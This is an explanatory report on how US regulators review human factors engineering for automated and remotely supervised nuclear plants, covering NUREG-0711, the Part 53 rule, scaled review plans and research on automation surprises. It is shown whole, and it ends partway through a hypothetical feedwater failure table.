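# Human Factors Engineering Review of AI-Mediated and Remotely Supervised Plants: What It Covers and Where It Falls Short

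## What does a human factors engineering review check?

Human factors engineering (HFE) applies knowledge of what people can and cannot do to the design of the systems they work with. In a nuclear power plant, this includes the control room's screens, alarms and switches, the written procedures, the training, the size of the shift, and the division of work between people and machines. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a plant, its specialists conduct an HFE review, in which they examine all of these and judge whether the staff could reliably carry out the tasks that safety depends on. The reviewers use a public NRC guide, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, Revision 3, 2012).

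### What operators do

A small crew of licensed operators, led by a shift supervisor, runs a reactor from its control room. They read instruments, respond to alarms, follow procedures, and control pumps and valves from panels or screens. Colleagues elsewhere in the plant handle equipment directly.

Some of this is manual control, but a growing part is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes when needed, as a driver does with cruise control. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, expect operators of advanced reactors to perform few manual actions in routine operation and to spend their time monitoring, diagnosing and dealing with exceptions. They also note that operators lose the vibration, sound and other physical cues that experienced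 people used to recognize a machine in trouble. A supervisor at a digital console has only the displays. Older plants are also moving toward supervisory control. Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues (2021) wrote *Development of an Assessment Methodology* for owners of existing US reactors who plan to run them for longer and to install automation that changes how the whole plant operates.

Reviewers use two concepts to describe how well a person copes with such work. The first, situation awareness, is how well the person perceives the plant's state, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. For example, an operator might see a water level falling, realise that a pump has stopped and foresee that a vessel will run dry. If the operator blamed a faulty gauge instead, they would have read the level correctly but failed to understand what it meant or predict what would follow.

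Workload is the sum of physical, mental and other demands that tasks place on a person. Too little workload is a problem as well as too much, and the NRC lists avoiding both among the general goals of an HFE programme. Supervisory control tends to produce both in turn. Morrow and Hughes Green describe periods of low engagement followed by a sudden spike in mental demand when something goes wrong. This pattern already occurs in today's plants, and they expect it to be stronger in advanced ones.

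Automation and autonomy overlap, and writers do not use the words consistently. Automation carries out a function that a person would otherwise perform. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses its own actions, including in conditions for which nobody wrote a specific rule. A relay that starts a pump when a level drops below a fixed value needs no human help, but it is not autonomous because it chooses nothing. For control room operators, the role left to them matters most. If an operator's only remaining control is a basic manual shutdown, the job is narrow and clear. If the system acts independently and the operator must still step in when something unforeseen happens, the operator has to understand what the system is doing and anticipate which situations it can't handle. Morrow and Hughes Green treat these two roles as markedly different design problems.

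### Three Mile Island and the rule that followed

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed. As coolant escaped through the valve, the operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

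As a result, the NRC's regulations (10 CFR 50.34(f)) now require a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles", and several of the specific requirements appear to address what the crew had lacked. The control room must show whether relief and safety valves are open or closed, and it must indicate unambiguously when core cooling is inadequate. It must also have a dedicated display of the few parameters that show whether the plant is maintaining its critical safety functions.

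The NRC considers a principle "state of the art" if human factors practitioners accept it when the applicant prepares the plan or product. A principle counts as accepted if it appears in a peer-reviewed standard or guidance document, or if research or industrial practice justifies it. A designer can therefore meet the rule for familiar technology by following the standards, but has to supply the justification for technology that has no standards yet.

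### How the review proceeds

NUREG-0711 divides the review into twelve elements in four groups: planning and analysis, design, verification and validation, and implementation and operation. The applicant works from the top down, starting with the plant's goals. It then identifies the functions that achieve them, assigns those functions to people or machines, breaks the human share into tasks, and only then designs screens and procedures.

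For most elements, the applicant submits either an implementation plan, which sets out the method for work still to be done, or a results summary report, which gives the outcome of finished work. The NRC accepts a plan only if it is complete, can be checked afterwards, and is detailed enough that different engineers following it would reach consistent results. These criteria matter because the agency can certify a reactor design based on plans for elements the applicant has not finished. Later inspections and tests must then confirm that the applicant did the work as promised.

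One task can illustrate the elements. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps feed water to steam generators, where it boils and carries heat away from the reactor. If the main feedwater pumps stop, an auxiliary pump must take over. Suppose this pump normally starts automatically, but an operator must start it by hand if the automatic start fails.

### Planning and analysis

**HFE programme management** comes first. The applicant submits a plan that describes the team, its authority, its schedule and a system for tracking open problems. Reviewers check that the team has the right mix of expertise, including at least one person who holds or has held a senior operator's licence, and the authority to hold back a product until a defect is resolved. The plan must cover the main control room, the remote shutdown facility, two emergency support centres and local control stations, so it includes the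 pump's controls wherever they are located.

In the **operating experience review**, the applicant reports what went wrong and what went well at earlier plants of similar design, drawing on event records and interviews with plant staff. If the new plant uses technology that those plants lacked, the applicant has to look at other facilities that already use it. Reviewers check that each relevant problem is either traced to a solution or listed as open in the tracking system. For the pump, the applicant would find out whether crews elsewhere had failed to start it, started the wrong one or not noticed that it had stopped.

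**Functional requirements analysis and function allocation** determines what the plant must do and who or what does it. For each high-level function, the applicant identifies the conditions that require it and the readings that show whether it is available, running, working, and can be stopped. For example, auxiliary feedwater is needed when the water level in the steam generators falls. Flow in the pipe shows that the pump is delivering water, and a recovering level shows that it is delivering enough.

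The applicant then gives a technical reason for every allocation. A need for speed, repetition or precision favours automation. The NRC's example is an action that must follow a pump trip within seconds, because an operator is unlikely to notice the need for it and complete it in time. The need for knowledge and judgement, and the need to keep people involved enough to take over, favour giving the task to people. The reviewer also considers the duties that automation leaves to operators (monitoring it, noticing its failure and assuming manual control) and whether one crew can handle all of its duties together.

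NUREG-0711 describes allocation on a five-level scale. NUREG-0700, its companion guide to interfaces, uses essentially the same scale and calls the top level "autonomous operation."

| Level of automation | Division of work | Auxiliary pump as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | People perform the function | The operator notices the falling level and starts the pump |
| Shared operation | Automation performs some parts, people the rest | Automation sets the valves and the operator starts the pump |
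| Operation by consent | Automation takes control when people direct it to, and they monitor it closely | The operator approves the start and automation runs the sequence |
| Operation by exception | Automation runs the function except in predefined situations that need a person | The pump starts and regulates itself, and the operator takes over on a listed fault |
| Fully automatic or autonomous | The function needs no human action | The pump starts, runs and stops by itself |

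The scale classifies automation by who acts, not by how it reaches its decision, so a simple relay and a trained statistical model can be at the same level.

**Task analysis** breaks the work assigned to people into individual tasks. For each task, the applicant submits a description of the time, workload, number of people and knowledge it requires, and the alarms, information and controls it depends on. To start the pump, for example, an operator acknowledges the alarm, selects the procedure, verifies that a valve is open, starts the pump and checks the flow. The analysis must also cover monitoring important automation and recognising when it has failed or degraded.

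For actions that matter most to safety, the applicant has to show that there is time:

time required + margin ≤ time available

Time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident. Time required comes from the documented sequence of steps, including the mental ones. In an invented example, if the steam generators allow 20 minutes, the steps take 8 and the margin is 5, the action passes with 7 minutes to spare. The inputs deserve more scrutiny than the arithmetic. The applicant may count only on instruments that would still work in that accident, and must take measures to limit bias in any times estimated by expert judgement.

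For **staffing and qualifications**, the applicant reports how many people the plant needs, what qualifications they must have, and which tasks each position performs. Reviewers compare the numbers with the federal staffing rule, or apply separate guidance if the applicant seeks an exemption. They also check whether anyone has duties that could conflict, such as opening a valve beside the pump and serving on the fire brigade.

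For **treatment of important human actions**, the applicant submits a list of these actions and explains how it selected them. An action belongs on the list if the formal accident analysis relies on an operator performing it, or if a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and what contributes to them, shows that it matters. For example, if the accident analysis assumes that someone starts a pump by hand, that action is listed even if the risk assessment ranks it low. Reviewers then check throughout the rest of the programme that the design makes errors in these actions less likely and easier to catch.

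### Design

**Human-system interface design** turns tasks into alarms, displays and controls. The applicant submits a description of the interfaces and how the crew will use them, the results of tests during development, and a style guide whose rules are precise enough to check. The NRC's example of a good rule is "Priority 1 alarms are shown in red". For the auxiliary pump, the regulations require the control room to provide both automatic and manual starting and to show the flow.

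Reviewers also examine failures of the interface and the automation. The applicant has to identify how such failures would affect the crew, what would alert the crew to them, and what backup the crew would switch to. For instance, a degraded sensor can lead operators to think the plant is disturbed when it is running normally.

**Procedure development** and **training programme development** are among the twelve elements, but applicants submit them, and the NRC reviews them, under a different chapter of its Standard Review Plan. For procedures, the applicant submits technical guidelines, a writers' guide and the procedures themselves. Reviewers check that the procedures are accurate and usable and that the applicant has tried them out, preferably on a simulator. Emergency procedures start from symptoms, so the crew can respond to a falling water level before knowing its cause. For training,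 the applicant submits a programme with objectives based on the task analysis and on problems found in earlier elements. An operator should learn how to start the pump, how the automatic start can fail and what that failure looks like on the screen.

### Verification and validation

The tenth element, **human factors verification and validation**, tests the finished design. A modern control room may contain thousands of interface items, so the applicant first chooses a sample of operating conditions. The sample must include every important human action and situations in which people monitor automation that matters to risk. It must not favor easy or textbook cases. One of the hard cases the NRC suggests is a leaking steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are slight and have other possible explanations, so the crew has to reason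 from its knowledge of the plant.

Two desk checks follow. Task support verification compares the interface with the task analysis. Every alarm and control the tasks require must be there, and a control that no task requires also counts as a defect because it adds clutter. Design verification compares each item with the style guide or other HFE guidelines, and partial compliance counts as a failure.

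Integrated system validation tests the design with operating crews, who work through scenarios on a simulator that closely reproduces the control room. In one scenario, the main feedwater fails, the auxiliary pump does not start, and the testers record whether the crew notices and how soon it acts. They also measure plant behaviour, errors, situation awareness and workload. For each measure, the applicant states in advance what counts as acceptable, and whether a bad result means the design fails or only helps to diagnose problems. The testers must have had no part in the design, and the crews must not have practised the chosen scenarios. Only a limited number of crews take part, so how much the results can prove is a separate statistical question.

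The applicant submits either the full test plan or the results. The NRC does not accept a plan that only promises to develop the method later. Each shortfall found in these checks becomes a "human engineering discrepancy". Reviewers examine how the applicant judged each discrepancy's importance, corrected it and checked the correction. They also examine whether several small discrepancies together make a large one.

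### Implementation and operation

**Design implementation** checks whether the plant as built matches the tested design. The applicant reports that the real panels, procedures and training match the validated versions, and explains how it settled every remaining issue. If the installers moved the pump's start button after the simulator tests, the discrepancy should show up here.

**Human performance monitoring** begins when fuel is first loaded. The applicant submits only a plan, since later inspections cover the results. Reviewers look for a programme that tracks performance over time and can detect a decline before it affects safety, for example through regular simulator training. If crews took longer each year to notice a failed pump start, the programme should show it. The NRC does not expect the plant to repeat the full validation.

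### NUREG-0700 and NUREG-0711

NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, contains criteria for interface features such as displays, alarms, controls and screen navigation. Reviewers use NUREG-0711 to judge the process that produced the interface. For the auxiliary pump's start button, a reviewer would use NUREG-0700 to check whether its label, position and feedback follow good practice, and NUREG-0711 to trace why the button exists, which task needs it, who will press it and what evidence shows that they can do so in time.

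The guides are also used together. Reviewers can use NUREG-0700 to judge an applicant's style guide, and an applicant without a style guide can verify its design directly against NUREG-0700. NUREG-0711 covers results as well as process, since validation measures what crews achieve. Validation is important because a crew can overlook the pump even when every item on the screen satisfies its guideline, and checking items against guidelines would not reveal this.

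The NRC has updated its interface guidelines, NUREG-0700, faster than their companion, NUREG-0711. The 2012 text of NUREG-0711 refers to the 2002 edition of the guidelines. Kovesdi and colleagues worked from Revision 3, published in 2020, and the NRC has since published Revision 4. Morrow and Hughes Green describe Revision 4 as a major step forward, with criteria for displays, alarms, navigation structures and other elements of digital control rooms, and say it is meant to keep pace with current technology. They list what it covers but not how it differs from Revision 3, so their description does not show how much of the content is new.

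### What would make a review adequate?

A review is adequate if it would detect a design whose operators cannot do what safety requires. This standard is more useful than checking whether all twelve elements are complete, because an applicant can complete and properly document every element and still build a plant that its crew cannot manage.

Suppose the plant's owner adds a machine-learning system that monitors the feedwater and advises the crew when to start the auxiliary pump. It works well for a year, so the operators check the water level less often. Then one day it gives no advice when it should, and nobody starts the pump. A review could have missed this weakness for any of three reasons.

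A reviewer may see the advisory system and worry about it, yet have no accepted criterion for how well such a system must explain its advice or how often it may be wrong. The NRC's definition of the state of the art makes this likely for new technology, because accepted practice takes time to form. Morrow and Hughes Green describe current NRC research into autonomous and remote operation to develop the guidance that reviewers will need.

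The method may have been unable to measure the problem. NUREG-0711 already has a relevant criterion, since it expects the design to support situation awareness and vigilance. But the NRC also expects validation crews to be freshly trained until their performance has levelled off, and simulator sessions are too short to show a habit that takes a year of uneventful shifts to form. The NRC does require applicants to document the limits of their tests, and it mentions a similar limit, which is that crews in a simulator face no conflict between production and safety.

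Alternatively, nobody may have examined function allocation. Applicants may leave out elements that do not apply if they give a reason, and the NRC's example is a change to a control room interface that does not alter the level of automation. The owner could argue that the advisory system fits that description, since a person still starts the pump. The review would then omit function allocation, including the question of who is watching the water level. A careful reviewer could reject the argument, because under NUREG-0711 applicants should also examine how a modification affects the crew's overall responsibilities, but the outcome would depend on that reviewer's judgement. Narrower reviews have the sound purpose of focusing effort where human action matters most, and the NRC's new Part 53 rule for advanced reactors relies on them more heavily.

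Each of these failures needs its own remedy. Better display guidelines would help a reviewer who lacks a criterion. But a short simulator test would still miss a habit that takes a year to form, and the guidelines would not help with a system that the applicant has persuaded the NRC to exclude from the review.

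## How does the new US rule fit the review to automated and remote plants?

Until 2026, companies applied to build US power reactors under Part 50 or Part 52 of the NRC's regulations. The agency had developed its human factors guidance for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many newer designs do not fit it. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), a guide for the agency's reviewers, describes reactors that are built in a factory, run for years without refuelling, have no conventional control room, or need few or no operators on site.

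In March 2026 the NRC added Part 53, a licensing framework that covers commercial reactors of any technology and ties its requirements to risk. Applicants can still use the older parts, and reviewers may also use the new guidance for some applications filed under them.

### What every plant must provide

Most of the rule's human factors requirements are in Section 53.730 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. The section extends Part 50's state-of-the-art standard from the control room to every location where people perform or support safety or emergency functions, and it applies even if the plant has no control room. An applicant could propose simple local panels, portable devices or an off-site centre, but would have to justify the choice.

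The section keeps the requirements introduced after Three Mile Island for displays of valve position and safety status. Licensed operators must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they work.

The applicant must submit a concept of operations. This describes the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, staffing and training, and how staff will manage normal operation, emergencies, maintenance, modifications, tests and inspections. A function allocation must then assign each safety function to human action, automation, active equipment such as pumps, passive features such as natural circulation, or inherent characteristics such as a chain reaction that slows as the fuel heats up.

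The Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines automation broadly, as any device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a function or task. This includes machine-learning systems, so an applicant has to describe their role in the plant, but the definition adds no requirement specific to systems that learn from data.

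### Two classes of plant

How much the applicant must prove about its operators depends on what happens if they do nothing. Under Section 53.800, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant is self-reliant if the NRC finds that it meets five criteria:

1. It satisfies the rule's basic safety performance criteria without counting on human action to mitigate an event.
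2. The risk assessment shows acceptable results for the analysed events, again without human mitigation.
3. The function allocation shows that no function required for safety relies on a human action credited in the analysis.
4. The plant responds to events using only features that credible human errors cannot disable and that nobody has to operate by hand when equipment fails.
5. The analysis finds no important human action needed for defence in depth, the layers of protection that back one another up.

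Every other plant is interaction-dependent. The difference affects both who runs the plant and what evidence supports the size of the crew.

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may operate the controls | Individually licensed operators and senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| What the staffing plan must show | Enough qualified operators to maintain the safety functions | Enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and keep someone responsible at all times |
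| Human factors analysis to support those numbers | Required | Not mentioned in the staffing requirement |
| Immediate shutdown from the operator's location | Required | Required |

Section 53.810 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Generally licensed reactor operators*, grants a licence to anyone employed in a position that may involve operating the controls of a self-reliant plant, so a generally licensed operator does not apply to the NRC for a personal one. The NRC can suspend the licence for an individual. The company trains and examines its operators under NRC-approved programmes, which may allow it to waive examinations.

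### Automatic load following and remote control

A load-following plant automatically changes its output to match expected demand in response to outside instructions or signals. This matters for licensing because changing output can involve changing reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away. Under Parts 50 and 52, the NRC has not allowed automatic load following or let unlicensed people change reactivity.

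Section 53.740 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility licensee requirements*, permits load following if an automatic protection system with extra-conservative limits, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation or that the plant's equipment cannot meet. The plant needs only one of the three, so automation can both follow demand and determine when to refuse it.

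The rule and the NRC's guidance for reviewers differ on when a licensed operator must monitor the plant. People may normally operate equipment that indirectly affects reactor power only while a licensed operator monitors the plant, but Section 53.740 lifts this condition during load following. Yet the NRC tells reviewers in one passage that the section requires a licensed operator to monitor automated reactivity control, and in another that it may. Applicants must comply with the rule but need not follow the guidance, so a reviewer could not insist on monitoring because of the guidance alone. At a self-reliant plant, monitoring is still required because the staffing plan must provide enough operators to monitor the reactor continually. However, this requirement does not establish whether those operators could recognise a bad decision by the automation.

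Load following is the only form of remote operation that Part 53 addresses, and the NRC expects other forms to need exemptions. Operators must be able to shut the reactor down from their location, but the requirement does not specify where that location must be. A company planning an off-site control centre would have to agree with the NRC on which provisions its design does not meet. The NRC also notes that the United States has no experience operating a commercial nuclear plant remotely, because the agency has never permitted control from an off-site centre under the older parts.

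The NRC has also proposed Part 57, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, which would establish rapid licensing for microreactors and similar low-risk designs so that they can be built in large numbers. The agency took comments until 15 June 2026. Its summary of the proposal describes a lighter regulatory burden and requirements in proportion to the hazard, but does not mention operators, staffing or human factors. Microreactor developers can also apply under Part 53, which already has requirements for all three.

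### How reviewers plan a scaled review

For a Part 53 application, reviewers write a plan for that particular plant rather than starting from the twelve elements of NUREG-0711 and working through them all. This approach comes largely from *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2021), which examined eight small reactor designs for the NRC. It identified five issues that existing reviews only partly addressed: important human actions, autonomous operation, staffing, interfaces and remote operation. In this approach, guides such as NUREG-0711 are resources that reviewers can adapt or set aside.

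The NRC made the change because, in its view, an unmodified NUREG-0711 review could be out of proportion to a small reactor's risk and still miss what is unusual about the reactor. The older approach requires an applicant to show that it followed the guidance or to justify an alternative. The scaled approach relies more on the reviewer's judgement, because the reviewer first has to decide which guidance is relevant.

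The NRC took public comments on the draft rule from October 2024 to February 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports 158 comments, including some from the reactor supplier Westinghouse, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Breakthrough Institute and Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC used feedback on the rule and its associated guidance to finalise the review plan guidance, and Appendix F of the review plan guidance describes how it resolved the comments.

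The planning process has five steps: characterisation, targeting, screening, grading and assembly of the review plan. An invented plant can show how they work.

Suppose a microreactor powers a mine and a nearby town. A dispatcher requests more or less power, and a machine-learning system sets how quickly the reactor responds. A separate, conventional protection system blocks any request outside fixed limits. Technicians visit the plant, but no operator works there. At a centre 300 kilometres away, two generally licensed operators watch this reactor and five others of the same design, and can shut down any of the six. The applicant claims that each reactor is self-reliant.

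#### Characterisation

The reviewer first uses the application to describe the plant, including the concept of operations, the safety analyses, the human actions that matter to safety, the applicant's HFE work, and any requirement the design does not meet. The NRC suggests a table with a row for each characteristic and columns for its source, the related HFE work, its safety importance, and the reviewer's notes.

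The row for the AI system might record that it sets the rate of power changes, that no accident analysis relies on it, and that the protection system can override it. The reviewer might also find no description of what the operators see when the AI system behaves unexpectedly. The concept of operations should raise further questions about who approves a new version of the model and what the operators do if they lose the data link.

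Reviewers should start collecting this information in meetings before the company applies. They then complete the first version of the plan during the acceptance review, when the NRC checks whether the application contains enough information for a full technical review. If reviewers find a gap at this stage, the company may have to supplement its application.

#### Targeting

The reviewer next decides which parts of the design and its operation may deserve examination, using three criteria. Risk importance comes from the plant's risk assessment. Safety significance covers features that matter but are hard to capture in a risk calculation, such as defence in depth. Uncertainty covers new features with little operating experience, or features whose design is unfinished. The review must also include any request for an exemption, whatever its estimated risk.

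Reviewers might not select the invented AI system for its risk importance, because the reactor stays safe whatever the system does, according to the applicant's analysis. They would select it for its uncertainty, because no comparable plant has a record of using one. The off-site centre qualifies for the same reason. Its remote shutdown control may also need an exemption.

The reviewer should also scrutinize the assignment of six reactors to two people. The NRC cites studies in which drone operators sometimes concentrated on one vehicle and neglected the others, or missed important changes in them. Someone dealing with an alarm at one reactor could similarly overlook a fault at another. The claim that no human action matters needs scrutiny too, because the whole case for generally licensed operators depends on it.

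#### Screening

In screening, the reviewer chooses which of the applicant's HFE activities to examine for each target. Applicants do not have to carry out every activity in NUREG-0711. But a review for an operating licence, or for a combined licence to build and operate a plant, should normally cover three:

- the functional requirements analysis and function allocation;
- the staffing plan;
- the treatment of important human actions.

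The reviewer can skip part of the review only if the underlying requirement does not apply. If an applicant says its plant has no important human actions, the reviewer still has to check that the applicant's methods could have found any.

For the invented plant, the function allocation should show how the AI system, the protection system and the operators divide the work. The reviewer would want to know whether the protection system is independent of the AI system. If the two share sensors, one faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading.

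The staffing plan should explain why two operators are enough. An NRC guide, DRO-ISG-2023-02, helps reviewers judge such plans for everyone responsible for safe operation, wherever they work. The review relies on the concept of operations, operating experience, function allocation, task analysis, job definitions and a validation of the plan. For the validation, an applicant can talk through scenarios at a table, run simulator studies or model human performance. However, the NRC wrote the guide for individually licensed operators and says reviewers may use it only in part for generally licensed ones.

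#### Grading

The reviewer then selects standards for judging each item. If the applicant followed a standard that the NRC has endorsed, the reviewer can concentrate on whether the applicant applied it properly. Otherwise, the reviewer must also decide whether the standard is good enough.

NUREG-0700 has criteria for interfaces to automation, which the reviewer could apply to the centre's displays. The NRC acknowledges that it has no specific criteria for fully automated systems. It also lacks adequate criteria for parts of adaptive automation, where the division of work between people and machines changes with conditions. The reviewer may look for a suitable standard from outside the agency, but if none exists, grading the review cannot provide one. The reviewer could therefore have no accepted way to judge the AI system, even though it clearly needs review.

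#### Assembly of the review plan

Finally, the reviewer selects enough items to support a decision on safety, removes duplicates and sets the method, staff and schedule for each. Most of the work consists of reading documents or watching the applicant carry out tests. NRC managers approve the plan, and reviewers update it as the application changes. A plan for the invented plant might include the following:

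| Target | Why it is included | Applicant's work to examine | Possible guidance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted load following | Uncertainty | Function allocation | NUREG-0700 on automation, plus an outside standard if one fits | Read the analysis |
| Two operators watching six reactors | Uncertainty | Staffing plan and its validation | Parts of DRO-ISG-2023-02 | Watch a simulator trial, if the applicant runs one |
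| Shutdown from the off-site centre | Safety significance and possible exemption | Interface design | NUREG-0700 | Read the design and watch a test |
| Claim that no human action is important | Safety significance | Method for identifying human actions | NUREG-0711 | Check the method with risk specialists |

The plan covers the plant's most unusual features. But the second row depends on a trial that the applicant may never have planned.

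### Does scaling remove the review that these operators need?

The NRC warns its reviewers that applications with generally licensed operators "might not include supporting HFE analyses." Their staffing review may then cover only whether the plant meets the self-reliance criteria and whether the operators can reliably perform the duties that protect the public. At the invented plant, two people would do a job that nobody has done at a US commercial reactor, yet the applicant could submit less analysis of that job than applicants for conventional plants must submit for familiar operator jobs.

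A good reply to this objection is that a self-reliant design is meant to keep the reactor safe even if its operators make a mistake, lose the data link or fall asleep. Detailed proof that they can respond to an accident within minutes would add little if the plant does not need their response. The NRC would also have to verify that the design meets the criteria, and the company must keep it meeting them after the plant opens. If all of this works, a poor display at the centre is much less dangerous than the same display at a plant that needs its crew.

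But verifying the claim requires some knowledge of human factors. One criterion is that credible human errors must not disable the safety features. For example, if air flowing through a duct cools the reactor after shutdown, a technician might cover the intake during maintenance and forget to remove the cover. The criterion applies to this error, but the applicant will protect against it only if someone has thought of it. An analyst who has never studied the maintenance task may conclude too easily that no credible error exists. The applicant therefore needs some analysis of human work to show that it can omit the rest of that analysis.

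The reply is weaker for work other than event mitigation. Section 53.805 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, requires these operators to be competent to control maintenance and changes to the plant, decide whether safety equipment is operable, evaluate emergency conditions and notify the authorities. Most of these duties involve keeping safety features ready before an accident or informing others once one has begun, and a plant that can stop an accident without human help can still depend on people for them.

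An analysis of the plant's response to events could miss operability decisions entirely, because they can arise before anything has happened that needs mitigation. Suppose that a sensor in the cooling duct shows slightly low airflow during the night. An operator at the centre, who cannot walk over to look, has to decide whether the sensor is faulty or the duct is partly blocked. If the operator wrongly decides that the sensor is faulty, the reactor may keep running with weakened cooling. The NRC recognises that passive and automated safety systems can shift people's work toward tests, inspections and surveillance, but a self-reliant plant's staffing plan need not include human factors evidence that its operators can do this work well.

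Emergency notifications raise a similar problem. A late or mistaken call to the local authorities could delay protection for people nearby, even though the call has no effect on the reactor itself. Two operators responsible for six plants might have to make several calls while still working out what has happened. The staffing plan must describe how the staff will cover emergency response and other support functions, but a trial that places realistic demands on the same two people would be stronger evidence than a description.

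The Code of Federal Regulations also gives generally licensed operators the authority to approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions when the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would provide it. Under the safety case, no human action should be necessary to mitigate the events it analyses, so an operator would need this authority in a situation that the analysis had left out or got wrong. The operator would then have to judge what was happening and whether the rules were making it worse, which would be demanding for someone who usually watches six reactors that run themselves.

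The training requirements supply some of the missing evidence. Section 53.815 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, requires the company to base its training on a systematic analysis of the operators' jobs and to test the knowledge and skills they need. A reviewer could use the job analysis to find difficult decisions or conflicting duties. But the examination tests operators individually, so it does not necessarily show whether two people can do the job for six reactors at once with the displays and communications they will actually have.

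The objection is therefore strongest for these remaining duties and weaker for accident mitigation, where a sound self-reliant design removes much of the need for evidence of human performance. The guidance leaves room for a closer review. It advises reviewers to consider focusing on the operators' responsibilities, authority, qualifications and training, and the requirement for state-of-the-art human factors design applies to both classes of plant. A reviewer could use that requirement to ask for a trial at the off-site centre, but the applicant could reply that the rule explicitly requires human factors analysis of staffing only for interaction-dependent plants. It would be better for the reviewer and the applicant to settle this before the application, while the applicant can still add a trial to its design programme.

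## Why does automation surprise its supervisors, and how strong is the effect?

A trial at an off-site centre would be of little use unless its designers knew what tends to go wrong between operators and automation. The best-known problem is the automation surprise, in which automation does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something expected. This can happen even when the automation works exactly as its designers intended, if the operator has the wrong idea of what it is doing.

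Researchers broadly agree on how surprises arise but disagree about whether the harm grows as a plant automates more of its work. Most of the evidence that it does comes from students performing laboratory tasks, and the main evidence against it comes from licensed reactor operators in realistic simulators.

### Ironies of automation

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published a short paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Dekker (2025) explains in *The ironies of human factors* that she used "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger. The problem she described was the unreliable human operator. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automation and taking over when it cannot handle a situation.

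People are bad at monitoring automation, because someone who watches a steady reading for hours will check it less and less carefully, however motivated they are. Taking over is also difficult, because automation generally works in ordinary conditions and stops working in unusual ones. The operator therefore has to take over when the plant is hardest to control, and with little recent practice.

More reliable automation can make failures more surprising. Operators who see a controller fail every month expect it to fail and know what the failure looks like. If it fails once in ten years, most operators will never have seen it happen. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a study for the NRC, cites the engineer Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which operators lose situation awareness and become less able to take over as automation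 becomes more capable and reliable.

Dekker applies Bainbridge's idea to human factors as a whole. Specialists often treat variation in how people work as a liability and try to control it through training, procedures, design and automation. Dekker argues that few of these measures would work if people couldn't adapt. Designers who distrust operators in ordinary conditions still end up relying on them to improvise when conditions are worst.

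### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how automation responds to a given input. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots managed cockpits with many modes. On an early Airbus A320, for example, the digits 33 could set a gentle descent at 3.3 degrees or a steep one at 3,300 feet a minute, depending on the mode. A pilot who mistakes one mode for another can give an instruction that would have been sensible in the mode they had in mind.

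Modes can also change without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target height or a sensor reading crosses a limit. The only sign may be a new label on a crowded display. In 2009 a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines jet approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level, so the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it was designed to do at touchdown. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, the aircraft stalled short of the runway, and nine people died.

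### Out of the loop

Someone who controls a process by hand learns from every action. When they open a valve, they see how quickly the flow responds and may notice that it is slower than yesterday. Once automation operates the valve, the operator can still read the level on the screen but must deliberately work out why it is steady and whether it will stay that way. In terms of situation awareness, the operator can still perceive the state of the process while becoming less able to understand and predict it.

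Researchers call this being out of the loop. It slows the operator when the automation hands over control, because the operator must first work out what state the plant is in, what the automation was doing about it and why it stopped. That leaves less time to fix the problem.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to take the absence of one as reassurance, without adequate checking. A person may follow wrong advice even though other instruments contradict it, or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Complacency is the related habit of checking automation less often as it proves reliable.

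An operator with six reactors to watch cannot verify every reading, so it is reasonable to spend the time on whatever fails most. But a long run of success in normal conditions is weak evidence that the automation will work in rare ones. Fleming and colleagues warn that operators can become overconfident in automation, or even dependent on it, and lose situation awareness as a result.

### Automation that hides a fault

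A controller that holds a reading steady also removes the most obvious sign of a fault. If a pump weakens, the controller opens a valve wider to keep the water level constant, so the fault shows only in the valve's position. Eventually the valve is fully open and the controller can't compensate any further, and the operator has to take over a plant that looked healthy shortly before.

Something similar happened on an Air Transat flight over the Atlantic in 2001. Fuel was leaking from one side of the aircraft, and an automatic system was moving fuel forward from a tank in the tail, which delayed the warning that the wings held unequal amounts of fuel. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the crew glided to a landing in the Azores.

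### A feedwater surprise, minute by minute

A hypothetical failure at a pressurised water reactor shows how these problems combine. An automatic controller keeps the water level in a steam generator at 50% by adjusting a feedwater valve. The main display shows the level in large digits and the controller's mode in small letters, and the valve's position is on another screen. If the valve has been fully open for two minutes and the level is still falling, the controller switches itself to manual and leaves the valve where it is.

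| Time | Plant and automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A feedwater pump begins to weaken. The controller opens the valve from 70% to 72%. | Sees a level of 50%. |
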